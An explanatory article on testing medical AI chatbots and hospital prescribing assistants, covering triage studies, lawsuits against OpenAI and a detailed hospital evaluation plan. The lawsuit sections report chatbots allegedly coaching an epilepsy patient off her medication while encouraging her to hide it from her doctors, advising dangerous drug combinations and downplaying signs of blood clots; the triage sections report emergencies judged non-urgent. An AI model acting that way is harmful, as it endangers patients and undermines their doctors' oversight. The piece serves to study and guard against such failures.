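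Patients do ask leading questions, especially when they have read something frightening or want to avoid a treatment. According to TagTeam's *Half of AI health answers are wrong even though they sound convincing*, the chatbots refused to answer only two of the 250 questions, and none reliably gave fully accurate references. Correcting a false assumption is sometimes more useful than refusing to answer. But the low number of refusals suggests that the companies were not relying on them to prevent bad answers.

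Ticong (2026) reports in *Grok Had Highest Share of ‘Highly Problematic’ Health Answers* that Grok gave the most highly problematic answers. This is weak evidence about which chatbot to choose, because each gave only 50 answers. The researchers also used free versions from February 2025, and companies have since replaced many of the models, so the percentages are out of date. The same questions would still make a useful test.

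### Models that did well until people used them

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots help people make decisions. The Oxford study involved 1,298 members of the British public and is separate from the antibiotic chatbot.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Each participant judged up to two scenarios, giving 600 responses per group.

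The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models:

| Measure | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition, working alone | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Named one while talking with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Chose the right course of action, working alone | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

In all three groups with a model, participants' final answers included a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. Participants with a model chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2% of cases, about the same as the control group. All groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

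The loss happened in two steps. First, participants often gave the models too little information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important details, and the participant added more symptoms later in only seven of those. Second, participants often failed to use a correct suggestion. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so they were barely better than chance at picking the right ones. Penda's clinicians also failed to use some good advice, but they were trained to judge it.

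The models also made mistakes. Two participants described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one received advice from the model to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Another conversation included Triple Zero, the Australian emergency number, which doesn't work in Britain. For patients, this is the equivalent of a model failing to follow a clinician's local rules, and it could delay help by several minutes in an emergency.

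Ordinary benchmarks would not have predicted these results. The researchers selected 236 *MedQA* questions about the conditions in the scenarios. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions about a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users got that scenario right. Language models playing the patient were also poor substitutes for the participants. They named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and how often they did so in each scenario showed no relationship to how often real users did.

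The study's participants were paid £2.25 to act out somebody else's symptoms, so they may have put in less effort than a frightened patient would. A real patient can also answer follow-up questions about symptoms that the scenario doesn't mention. The scenarios covered fairly common conditions, and the researchers collected the data between August and October 2024, with models that are now old. Some of these limits affect the comparison with the control group less, because both groups did the same task. That comparison suggests that those models were about as useful as a search engine for deciding where to seek care.

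### Emergencies in ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Less than seven weeks later, Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai Health System in New York published what they call its first independent evaluation, according to Healthcare Brew (2026). They tested triage, the task of deciding how urgently a patient needs care.

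Clinicians wrote 60 vignettes in 21 areas of medicine. Three physicians independently rated the urgency of each vignette as non-urgent, semi-urgent, urgent or emergency, using guidelines from 56 medical societies. The researchers ran every vignette under 16 conditions, producing 960 answers. The conditions varied details such as the patient's race, gender or lack of insurance (TechBriefly, 2026).

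ChatGPT Health understated the urgency in 52% of its answers about emergencies and overstated it in 65% of those about non-urgent problems, according to AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*. It handled textbook emergencies such as strokes and severe allergic reactions well. But it advised some patients with impending respiratory failure or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, to get an evaluation within 24 to 48 hours, according to Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies*, and either condition could kill a patient before then.

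The system did best on the two middle levels, which suggests that it tended to give moderate advice, such as seeing a doctor soon. If its mistakes had been random errors of one level up or down, it would have done worst on those levels, because answers there can be wrong in either direction. Moderate advice is reasonable when a case is unclear, but it can be fatal in an emergency.

Lack of knowledge does not explain every failure. Digital Health Insights reported that some answers correctly explained the danger but still recommended waiting. Similarly, the NHS medication system was much better at spotting a problem than at choosing the right action. A test that checked only whether the answer mentioned the danger would have missed these failures.

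According to Fox News, the researchers also found that the product's warnings about suicide were inconsistent, sometimes directing people at lower risk to a crisis line but failing to do so for others who described suicidal thoughts.

The 52% figure is less precise than you would expect from 960 answers, because only some of the 60 vignettes were emergencies and each appeared 16 times. One difficult vignette could therefore account for up to 16 failures. The vignettes were also written descriptions rather than conversations with patients. Real users might do worse because they leave out symptoms, as they did in the Oxford study, or better because the chatbot can ask them questions and they can press it for a clearer answer.

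OpenAI's launch announcement said the product "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment". This warning doesn't deal with the main problem, because a person with chest pain who asks whether to go to hospital still needs a triage decision. The study's senior author, Girish Nadkarni, nevertheless told Healthcare Brew that "the need for these tools is real", given how many people struggle to get care. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* says the team plans to test medication safety, children's care and languages other than English.

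### Lawsuits over drugs and delayed care

California courts are being asked to decide when a chatbot's maker is responsible for medical advice. In July 2026, Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026). His allegations are in the complaint, Tech Justice Law's *Scott Winters v. OpenAI, Inc* (2026).

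Winters had been having dizzy spells, and he alleges that GPT-4o diagnosed him with dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure. He says the chatbot encouraged him to stay in a recliner and told him that his condition would not be serious until he had another eight to ten episodes. On 13 July 2025, blood clots in both lungs nearly killed him. Hours earlier, he had asked about tenderness in his groin, which can be a sign of a clot, and the chatbot allegedly called it "not something dangerous". He says his doctors thought his immobility had probably caused the clots.

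The pastor is seeking damages and wants OpenAI to suspend its consumer health products until independent auditors certify them, according to Legal Newsline's *Pastor says ChatGPT medical advice nearly killed him*. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT 'Preyed on Pastor's Faith' and Left Him Hours From Death* reports that OpenAI's spokesperson responded that "ChatGPT is not a doctor" and that blaming chatbots for personal health mishaps is misguided. News coverage up to early December 2026 mentions no ruling.

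On 27 October 2026, the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with epilepsy, sued OpenAI over her death. They allege that GPT-4o gave her a schedule for cutting her anti-seizure drug, lamotrigine, from 400 mg a day to nothing in about 25 days, and at times encouraged her to hide this from her doctors. The medical examiner recorded sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, according to City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper*. Her neurologist said he would not have considered reducing the drug, given her history.

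Mint's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over GPT-4o’s alleged role in woman’s death* (2026) reports that The New York Times reviewed more than 270,000 messages between Wan and ChatGPT and found that she had expressed concern about the reduction at least 158 times. The account of the conversations is therefore better supported than it would be by a complaint alone. The messages do not establish whether the advice caused her death. Stopping an effective drug raises the risk of seizures, but people who take their medicine as prescribed can also die this way.

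Lawyers for the epilepsy patient's parents argue that OpenAI could have prevented ChatGPT's advice. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that the company's published rules for its models firmly ban reproducing copyrighted text but give lower authority to the guidance on regulated medical advice. A complete ban on discussing prescriptions would leave many people's sensible questions about side effects or missed doses unanswered. A narrower rule could stop a chatbot from writing a schedule for coming off an epilepsy drug unless the prescriber had approved it, although the chatbot would have to rely on the user's word for that approval.

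Two further suits involve combinations of drugs. Samuel Nelson, a college student, died of an overdose. His family alleges that ChatGPT recommended mixing Xanax, a sedative, with kratom, a plant-based drug, and suggested that he could add Benadryl, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026). According to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026), David Rosenthal alleges that ChatGPT advised him on doses and supported his decision not to take a mood stabiliser, though his complaint acknowledges that it sometimes urged him to follow his doctor's orders.

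These claims come from plaintiffs, whose lawyers chose which messages to quote, and they can't show how common such advice is. But even a very low rate would matter because so many people use chatbots this way. OpenAI says that more than 300 million people a week now ask ChatGPT about health and wellness. If one in a million of them received advice that led to serious harm, that would be more than 300 people a week.

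The suits also describe months of chatbot use by Winters and Wan, which none of the tests covered. Winters alleges that the chatbot gave fewer warnings as his exchanges with it grew longer. When he asked about a numb thigh in October 2024, it had explained when to seek care and advised him to consult a healthcare provider. A chatbot that becomes less careful later could therefore still do well on a single-question test.

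### Do newer models solve the problem?

OpenAI emphasises that Wan used an old model. It removed GPT-4o from the consumer version of ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 and says newer models are better at recognising when someone may need urgent help.

Other tests make this claim plausible. GPT-6 Astra Pro did far better than the average model on Epstein's questions about urgent care, and the best system on the Stanford consultation cases rarely made a potentially severe error. OpenAI's own reviewers judged that its newer models adapt better to local context. A patient who gives a current model a complete description of their symptoms will probably get much better advice than a participant in the Oxford study could have got from Llama 3.

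However, those tests used clear written cases, and the Oxford participants had trouble using models that already did well on such cases. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but think it is unclear whether their users will do better. That may depend on how well a model interviews the patient. A model that asks the student with the headache how suddenly the pain began, and then gives one clear instruction instead of a list of possible conditions, could prevent both losses the Oxford team found.

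## Designing tests on written and recorded cases

A hospital considering buying a system needs to know how it would do with the hospital's own patients, protocol and formulary. Staff can learn much of this before any clinician sees the system, by running it on written cases and past records. Suppose the invented hospital that treated the 76-year-old woman with weak kidneys is considering an assistant that recommends treatment for common infections.

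Public benchmark scores are a poor substitute for such a test. A test has construct validity if it measures what its designers intend. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) divides construct validity into several parts, including content validity (whether the tasks cover every important aspect) and predictive validity (whether the results predict later performance). For an infection assistant, *MedQA* has weak content validity because its questions leave out local formularies.

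There is little evidence on how well benchmarks predict clinical performance. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2025) compared three models' benchmark results with their results on 100 published clinical cases. The correlation was 0.946 for *MedQA* and 0.995 for the benchmark that the researchers had rated most valid of the three they compared. With only three models, even a correlation of 0.995 falls just short of statistical significance (p ≈ 0.06).

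The hospital's own test could have nine parts:

| What the hospital does | Failures this can find | Failures this can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Takes cases from its own records | Facts overlooked in long, untidy notes | Problems with patients unlike recent ones |
| Asks for free-text answers | Errors that a list of options would hide | Errors that the scorers don't notice |
| Checks each drug by program | Off-formulary drugs, unmet conditions, wrong doses and durations | Missing care, or a listed drug for the wrong illness |
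| Asks with and without the governing rule | Missing rules and misapplied rules | Rules that are themselves unsafe for the patient |
| Changes one fact at a time | Advice that ignores an allergy or a test result | Errors that need an unusual combination of facts |
| Includes cases to decline | Definite answers without enough information | Needless refusals, unless answerable cases are included too |
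| Repeats each case | Advice that varies from run to run | Mistakes the assistant makes every time |
| Has clinicians score harm and omissions | Dangerous advice and missing care | Errors too rare to appear in the sample |
| Checks any model grader against clinicians | Harmful answers that the grader passes | Mistakes that the clinicians share |

The hospital should set its pass marks before anyone sees a result. It should also record the version of the assistant and test it through the same screen or connection that its doctors will use.

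### Cases from the hospital's records

Staff could list everyone the hospital treated for a common infection in the past three months and choose 300 of them at random. They would cut off each patient's record just before the doctor prescribed, because later entries would give away the answer.

Chen and colleagues measured how much the different parts of the patient's record matter in *RxEval*, their test of single prescriptions. GPT-5 Mini's F1 fell by 8.4 points without the patient's history, allergies and usual medicines, and by 7.4 points without the timeline of tests and treatments. The hospital should therefore give the assistant both, however untidy, in the form it would receive them in practice.

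However, *RxEval* leaves out moments when doctors only continued old medicines or placed routine orders. This makes the test harder, which helps when comparing models. But a hospital that wants to know how often its assistant will make mistakes has to include easy cases as often as they occur in practice. The benchmark *LLMEval-Med* (2025) combines material from health records with scenarios designed by experts, so its scores can't be read as error rates in ordinary care either.

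Two infection specialists could write the answer key by using the current protocol to decide which treatments are acceptable for each patient. The doctor's actual prescription should not be the key, because it may have been wrong. The specialists should decide before they see the assistant's answers, because the reviewer in the NHS study was probably swayed by the system's opinion.

The hospital should keep the cases unpublished and hidden from the vendor. A vendor that knows the cases can adjust its product to pass them without improving it for other patients. For the same reason, the hospital needs new cases to retest the product after the vendor has fixed the failures. Testing on patient records also requires privacy approval, and the system must run either inside the hospital's network or under a contract that forbids the vendor to keep the data.

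### Free text instead of options

Models can do much worse when the familiar right answer is missing from a list. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 *MedQA* questions and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 of them. All six models did worse on the altered versions of those 68:

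| Model | Original questions | Altered questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% |

Bedi and colleagues think models partly match patterns from their training instead of reasoning. They may be right, but the altered question is also harder, because the model has to reject every drug or diagnosis on the list instead of recognising a good one. Doctors might score lower on it too, but the researchers didn't test any. The models are also old, and scores fell least for the two designed to reason at length before answering, so current models' scores may well fall less.

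A hospital's test shouldn't give the assistant a list of treatments that includes the right one, because nobody does that on a ward. The question should look like one a busy doctor would type, such as "What should I give her, and for how long?"

Chen and colleagues chose multiple choice for *RxEval* because free text is hard to score reliably. One drug can have several names, and more than one drug may be acceptable, as with metoprolol and carvedilol for heart failure. A program can match most of the different names, and the specialists' list of acceptable treatments shows which drugs to accept.

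### An automatic formulary check

Suppose the assistant tells the woman's doctor to give "Monurol 3 g by mouth, single dose". Checking this against the formulary takes five steps:

1. Software copies the drug, dose, route and duration into separate fields. A language model can do this, as long as it only copies what the answer contains.
2. A dictionary of brand names and spellings converts "Monurol" to fosfomycin.
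3. The program looks up fosfomycin in the formulary that was in force on the day of the test, and finds it.
4. It compares the conditions with her record. Her hospital allows fosfomycin only when a culture has shown resistance to the other drugs, and she has had no culture, so the recommendation fails.
5. It compares the dose, route and duration with the limits in the protocol.

The program should report an unlisted drug separately from a listed drug whose conditions the patient doesn't meet, because the assistant may need the drug list to avoid the first error and the patient's laboratory results to avoid the second. If the answer names only "a suitable antibiotic", the program should send it to a pharmacist instead of passing it.

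A formulary check doesn't need a single right answer, so it avoids much of Chen and colleagues' objection to free text. It does need to match individual drugs. Many older tests accept any drug in the same class, but Chen and colleagues point out that heparin and enoxaparin share a class code even though only heparin is safe in severe kidney disease. Dose and route matter too, and their example is methotrexate, which treats rheumatoid arthritis at low oral doses and is used as chemotherapy at high intravenous doses.

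Simple text matching won't be enough to score the answers. When Epstein rechecked 107 pairs of answers that his software had marked wrong, a program that ignored differences in capitals, dashes and articles matched only 25 of them. Most of the others paraphrased the answer key. A pharmacist should therefore check every answer the hospital's program can't match, and a random 100 of those it can.

Public benchmarks are unlikely to supply the formulary cases for this test. *RxEval*'s instructions for checking wrong answer options rule out any that are wrong because the hospital doesn't stock the drug or prefers another. This makes sense in a benchmark for researchers everywhere, but it deliberately removes the errors that a formulary check is meant to catch.

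The program would also approve nitrofurantoin for the woman with weak kidneys unless somebody had added a limit for kidney function. Checking the drugs in an answer cannot reveal whether the assistant ordered a urine culture.

### With and without the rule

When the assistant gets a case wrong, the hospital needs to know whether to fix the search or replace the model. Staff can find out by running each case three ways: with no local documents, with what the assistant's search returns, and with the right page of the protocol added by hand. In Epstein's Australian test, most wrong answers became right once the model had the rule.

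If the assistant answers wrongly with its own search but correctly when the relevant page is added by hand, the search is probably at fault. If it answers wrongly both times, the model has probably misapplied the rule, although staff should first check the answer key. The run without documents shows what a doctor would receive if the search failed. Ideally the assistant would report that it had found no guidance, but it may give a confident answer from its training.

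Test cases must include patients whose diagnosis is still uncertain. Bergamaschi and colleagues let Gemini 3.8 Flash choose up to five articles by title from a catalogue of 354. The model's choices included the right article for 97.3% of treatment cases, where doctors usually knew or suspected the illness, but for only 56.1% of cases where the task was to find the diagnosis. An infection assistant tested only on confirmed bladder infections could score very well and then fail with a feverish, confused patient who might have an infection of the bladder, chest or skin.

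### Changing one fact at a time

An assistant can recommend reduced-dose cefalexin for the 76-year-old woman without having noticed her kidney function. To find out, the hospital can change that one fact and see whether the advice changes too. Suppose the protocol's first choice for women with healthy kidneys is nitrofurantoin. These are some useful changes:

| Change to the case | What the advice should do |
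|---|---|
| Her kidney function is 85 instead of 25 | Switch to nitrofurantoin |
| She has a serious allergy to cefalexin | Refer to a specialist, as no listed drug is both safe and permitted |
| A culture shows resistance to everything except fosfomycin | Switch to fosfomycin, because she now meets the condition |
| The pharmacy has run out of cefalexin | Avoid cefalexin and tell the doctor to call the pharmacist |
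| The notes describe the same facts in different words | Stay the same |

The pregnancy case needs a younger patient, such as a 30-year-old woman about to receive trimethoprim. Adding an early pregnancy to her record should change the choice of drug, because trimethoprim interferes with folate, which the developing baby needs. Changing the case so that the drug is out of stock tests the whole product as much as the model, because an assistant with no connection to the pharmacy's stock records will fail unless someone types in that the drug has run out.

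Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning*, tested 28 models on 467 multiple-choice questions they wrote from published drug-safety rules. In 284 of these, the model had to apply a rule to a patient. The other 183 tested whether it noticed that a changed fact, such as age or kidney function, had altered which rule applied. Average accuracy was 63.6% on the ordinary questions and 45.1% on those with changed facts.

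Models did worse on pairs, getting both versions of a case right only 20.0% of the time on average. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both right 48.3% of the time. A hospital should also score its cases in pairs, because an assistant that always recommends cefalexin will be right for one of the woman's two kidney results by luck.

Models were better at applying a warning when a fact made it relevant (57.7%) than at dropping one that no longer applied (37.1%). In one case, the rule required a lower dose of the painkiller tramadol when kidney function was below 30. The model noted that the patient's was 52 and correctly reasoned that none of the listed drugs needed a lower dose, but it still chose tramadol as the drug that did. When models wrongly kept a warning, 85.6% of their explanations mentioned the changed fact, so a hospital that scored only the explanations would miss many of these mistakes.

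The multiple-choice format may account for part of this weakness. When a warning no longer applies, the right option can be "None of the above", and Bedi and colleagues found that models do badly when that is the right answer. The free-text test would show whether the weakness persists without answer options. If it does, patients could miss the best treatment because of an unnecessary warning, as with the woman in the NHS study who was told to stop using a harmless painkiller gel.

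Accuracy also varied widely with the type of fact that changed. Hou and colleagues report average accuracy of 84.5% when the fact was pregnancy, 51.5% when it was kidney function or a dose limit, and 30.0% when a rule depended on the patient having a particular condition. The hospital should therefore write more pairs about kidney function and other medical conditions than about pregnancy.

#### A control for rewording

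Changing a fact also changes the wording, and models sometimes react to wording alone. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 *MedQA* questions, and DeepSeek-R1 gave a different answer 14.9% of the time. It also changed 14.1% of its answers when a single sentence was paraphrased. The difference between the two rates was not statistically significant, so the 14.9% rate alone is not evidence of gender bias.

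The hospital should therefore pair each changed case with a reworded one in which every fact stays the same. If the advice changes in 5 of 30 cases when staff alter the patient's sex, and in 4 of 30 when they only rephrase a sentence, the advice is unstable but the test gives no evidence of bias. Epstein reworded 15 questions for ten models, and the models' answers stayed the same between 67% and 93% of the time. The experiment was small and can't be reproduced with his published software.

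Changing a patient's details should alter the model's answer in some cases but not in others. In examples from *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), doubling a patient's weight from 50 to 100 kg changed the right starting dose of heparin, but changing a patient from a man to a woman did not change the right answer to a question about bowel disease. A specialist has to decide in advance how each change should affect the answer.

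Staff should also make the change where the fact normally appears in the record. An allergy in the middle of a long admission note is a fairer test than the same allergy in the last sentence of the question. *MedEinst* (2026), a test of diagnosis, keeps a long list of symptoms the same and changes one line of the patient's history from a collapsed lung to a blood clot in a deep vein.

The position of the allergy list can strongly affect a model's answers. Chen and colleagues collected 137 answers in which two Gemini Flash models had chosen a drug the patient was allergic to, and asked again with the allergy list repeated at the end. The models avoided every such drug in 117 of the cases (85.4%). If the hospital finds many missed allergies, the vendor may be able to reduce them by repeating the list in the same way.

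### Cases the assistant should decline

In some cases, the model should hold back a recommendation, such as when the patient has a rare infection that the protocol doesn't cover or the record lacks a fact that decides the treatment. A bare refusal is not very useful here. If the woman's kidney result is missing, a good response would ask the doctor to check it and explain that the choice of drug depends on it, without recommending a drug.

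Each of these cases needs a paired case that the assistant can answer, because otherwise it could pass them all by declining everything. Epstein used pairs of immunisation questions on the same topic, with a guideline directive for only one question in each pair. In only 23 of 140 attempts (16.4%), models both held back on the question without a directive and answered the other. For the infection assistant, the paired case could be the same patient with the kidney result restored.

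### Repeating each case

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce different advice. Landon, Savage and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios*, put four hospital cases to six systems, five times each in fresh sessions. These were the systems' majority recommendations:

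| Decision | How the six systems divided |
|---|---|
| Give blood to a man with heart failure and a haemoglobin level just below the usual limit | 4 for, 2 against |
| Restart a blood thinner two days after a bleeding ulcer | 3 for, 3 against |
| Send a man home after pneumonia, despite a slightly worse kidney result | 3 for, 3 against |
| Give a short-acting blood thinner while the usual one is paused for a procedure | 1 for, 5 against |

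Some systems also gave one recommendation in three runs of the same case and the opposite in two. Only OpenEvidence gave the same recommendation every time in all four cases.

The researchers deliberately chose decisions on which guidelines give little direction and doctors differ. In a summary for Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute, they write that six clinicians would probably disagree too. So the results don't show that two-fifths of the advice was wrong, and an assistant should vary less on decisions with a clear protocol, such as how to treat a bladder infection. But a doctor who asks only once can't see that the next answer might be the opposite. Landon and colleagues note that none of the systems' answers explicitly mentioned how uncertain these decisions were. The models date from early 2025, so the test is worth repeating with newer ones.

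A system can give the same advice every time and still make mistakes. All five times, Gemini 2.0 Flash recommended keeping the pneumonia patient in hospital because it misapplied the definition of acute kidney injury. OpenEvidence always recommended restarting the blood thinner after the ulcer, but it was the only system that didn't mention the patient's risk of a stroke. *Assessing the Limitations of Large Language Models*, a test on records of patients with heart valve disease, found that GPT-4 and PaLM 2 gave each patient the same treatment recommendation across ten runs, but every model in the study produced some hallucinations.

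If the assistant gives a harmful answer to a case one time in ten, five runs have a 41% chance of showing it at least once (1 − 0.9⁵), and twenty runs have an 88% chance. The hospital could therefore run every case five times and the most dangerous ones twenty times. It should report both the share of all answers that were harmful and the share of cases with at least one harmful answer.

Running the same cases repeatedly does not replace testing on more patients. Sixty cases run five times each produce 300 answers about only 60 patients, and one difficult case can account for five of the failures.

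### How many cases are enough?

A small test can easily miss a common problem. In the review of Penda's 2024 records, 7.8% of the visits in which clinicians had asked for a full consultation produced actively harmful advice. If the infection assistant had the same rate, the chance that 30 random cases would show no harmful advice is:

(1 − 0.078)³⁰ ≈ 0.09

If a system gives harmful advice to one patient in thirteen, a hospital that tests it on 30 cases has about a 9% chance of seeing no harmful advice.

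The same formula shows what a clean result can rule out. If *n* random cases show no harm, the 95% upper limit is the harm rate *p* at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For large samples, the limit is close to 3 divided by *n*:

| Random cases, all without harmful advice | 95% upper limit on the harm rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

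If a model gives no harmful advice in 300 test cases, harmful errors are probably not common, but it could still give harmful advice for nearly one patient in 100. At a hospital that treats 10,000 infections a year, that could be almost 100 patients.

If 23 of the 300 cases produced harmful advice, the measured rate would be 7.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5% to 11%. This is precise enough to reject a system when the pass mark is a harmful-advice rate of 2% or lower. Results close to a pass mark need far more cases. Epstein estimates that he would need about 350 questions to show that a model scoring 92.7% was truly below 95%.

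#### Rare errors need targeted cases

Suppose one infection patient in 100 has very weak kidneys, and the assistant recommends a dangerous overdose for one in ten of them, or one infection patient in 1,000 overall. A random sample of 300 infection patients would include about three with very weak kidneys and would have a 74% chance of showing no overdose. The hospital would need about 3,000 random cases for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

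If staff instead picked 30 patients with very weak kidneys, they would have a 96% chance of seeing at least one overdose (1 − 0.9³⁰). They would need about 3,000 randomly chosen patients to have the same chance.

Targeted cases can't replace the random sample, though. They exaggerate the overall error rate because they include a much higher proportion of difficult patients than the hospital normally sees. Staff can correct for this by weighting each group's error rate by how common the group is (here, 10% of 1% is 0.1%). Targeted cases also miss dangers nobody thought of. Few people would have thought to test the Kenyan abbreviation that Penda's tool misread, and reviewers found that error only by reading ordinary records.

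A reasonable plan for this hospital would be 300 random cases and 150 targeted ones, with 30 of the targeted cases each for poor kidney function, serious allergies, pregnancy, restricted or out-of-stock drugs, and questions the assistant should decline. The reworded and answerable partner cases would be in addition to these 450.

### Clinicians score harm and omissions

Two clinicians should score each answer independently, with a third to settle disagreements. They need a list of what each patient requires before they start, because a missing urine culture is easy to overlook in a well-written answer. They should record harm, omissions and breaches of the protocol separately. As in NOHARM, good advice elsewhere in the answer shouldn't cancel out a severe error.

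Bergamaschi and colleagues offer a grading scale that the hospital could adapt. Their lowest grade is for a contraindicated treatment, an unsafe dose or a missed sign of a life-threatening problem. The next is for a significant omission or poor choice without an immediate risk of severe harm. The third is for care that is safe but not ideal, for example because it leaves out routine monitoring, and the top grade is for acceptable care. The scale has no grade for recommending an effective drug that the hospital doesn't stock, so the formulary result needs its own column.

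The definition of harm matters as much as the number of cases. Penda's own team found nothing unsafe in 100 responses. If the independent reviewers' rate of 7.8% had applied to those responses, the chance of finding none would have been about one in 3,400, so the two groups probably had different ideas of what was harmful. The hospital should give its scorers written examples of each grade and have them discuss 20 practice cases before they start scoring.

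Some of the answers should be the original doctors' prescriptions, in the same format as the software's and without a label showing their source. This would show how often the hospital's doctors make the same mistakes, and scorers who don't know the source can't be stricter with the software. If two clinicians each spend four minutes on an answer, scoring one answer to each of the 450 cases would take 60 hours of clinician time. Scoring all five runs would take 300 hours, so many hospitals will want a model to do some of the scoring.

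### Checking a model grader

A model grader can look accurate while missing the answers that matter most. Suppose clinicians find 15 harmful answers among 300. A grader that passed everything would agree with them 95% of the time. A more useful grader might produce these results:

| | Grader flags harm | Grader passes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians found harm | 9 | 6 |
| Clinicians found no harm | 9 | 276 |

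Both graders agree with the clinicians on 285 of the 300 answers, or 95%, but the first catches none of the 15 harmful answers and the second catches nine. The hospital should therefore look at the share of harmful answers that a grader catches, which is 60% for the second grader. With only 15 harmful answers in the test, that grader's true share could be anywhere from about 36% to 80%.

The grader in the Google study gave 178 of 200 plans the same grade as physicians did, and 192 a grade no more than one step away. The other eight grades were off by at least two steps, enough to confuse acceptable care with a significant omission. Only one of the 200 plans contained what physicians considered a major deviation, so even perfect agreement would have revealed little about whether the grader could detect dangerous advice. Bergamaschi and colleagues also found that the grader repeated its own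 grade 98.5% of the time, but a grader can also be consistent in missing the same error.

Staff can plant harmful answers to get enough of them. A pharmacist could take 100 good answers and add one dangerous fault to each, such as a full dose for a patient whose weak kidneys require a lower one, a penicillin for a patient allergic to it, or a missing referral. If the grader catches 95 of these, its true detection rate for such faults is probably between 89% and 98%. Planted faults may be easier to spot than real ones, so the hospital should report the detection rates for the two separately.

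Staff should adjust the grader's instructions using one set of answers and measure its accuracy on another, which the Google researchers didn't do. Even a well-tested grader should only sort the answers for clinicians, who would read everything it flagged and a random sample of what it passed. If they read 300 of the passed answers and found no harm, probably no more than about 1% of the rest would contain harm that the clinicians could recognise.

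## Silent running, staged release and trials

Even if the infection assistant passes every test on written and past cases, the hospital doesn't know whether the live record will contain the same facts in time, what doctors will do with the advice, or whether patients will be better off.

A patient's record is often more complete afterwards than it was during care. A nurse may ask about allergies at nine o'clock and type the answer at noon, and the record may then date it to nine. A test on past cases would include the allergy, but an assistant used live that morning would have to advise without it. Past cases also can't show whether a doctor would notice a bad recommendation, or how a patient would have fared on a treatment they never received.

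The hospital can find these things out in stages, with more risk to patients at each one. These are suggestions for the invented hospital, which treats 10,000 infections a year:

| Stage | What to measure | Who reviews it | What should halt the rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running for eight weeks | Missing or late data, harmful advice, breaches of the protocol and formulary | An infection specialist, a pharmacist and the records team | Allergies or kidney results that don't reach the assistant, or more harmful advice than the pass mark allows |
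| Supervised release to about ten doctors | How often doctors use the advice, what they accept, and errors that a pharmacist intercepts | A safety group that meets weekly and can switch the assistant off | Serious harm to which the advice contributed, nine harmful recommendations in the first 200 patients, or a collapse in use |
| Randomised trial | Patients' recovery, side effects, intensive care and deaths | An independent committee that sees the results as they come in | Clear signs that patients with the assistant are doing worse |

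### A surgical system that failed on paper

A system can fail before it reaches the first stage. Andrews and colleagues (2026) tested a language model that advises on surgical prophylaxis, the antibiotic patients receive shortly before an operation to prevent infection (*Pre-implementation safety evaluation of an AI decision-support system for surgical antimicrobial prophylaxis*, Internal Medicine Journal). According to a summary by the medical education site Omnicuris, the researchers prompted the model to base its advice on public guidelines, gave it 20 simulated operations, and had local clinicians judge the results.

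The clinicians found clinically significant risks in two of the 20 scenarios. The model left out a drug against anaerobic bacteria, which live in the bowel and can cause infections after abdominal surgery. It also failed to recommend another dose during a long operation, when the level of the first dose in the blood falls. Its accuracy was 100% for dosing, 70% for timing and 45% for citations. The dosing score is misleading because a patient can receive the right first dose and still not get the second.

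With only 20 scenarios, the true rate of significant risks could be anywhere from about 1% to 32%. That range was precise enough for the researchers to decide that the system was not ready for use. Even finding no significant risks in 20 scenarios would not have been enough to approve it.

### 493 past admissions in Bucharest

In a much larger test, Antonie, Ionescu and colleagues (2026) used real patients' records to compare an OpenAI model with the doctors at an emergency hospital in Bucharest (*Large Language Model Recommendations for Empiric Antibiotics Versus Clinician Prescribing*). For 493 admissions from 2020 to 2024, most of them for pneumonia, they asked the model which antibiotics it would give in the first 24 hours. The prompt included the hospital's own data on resistance.

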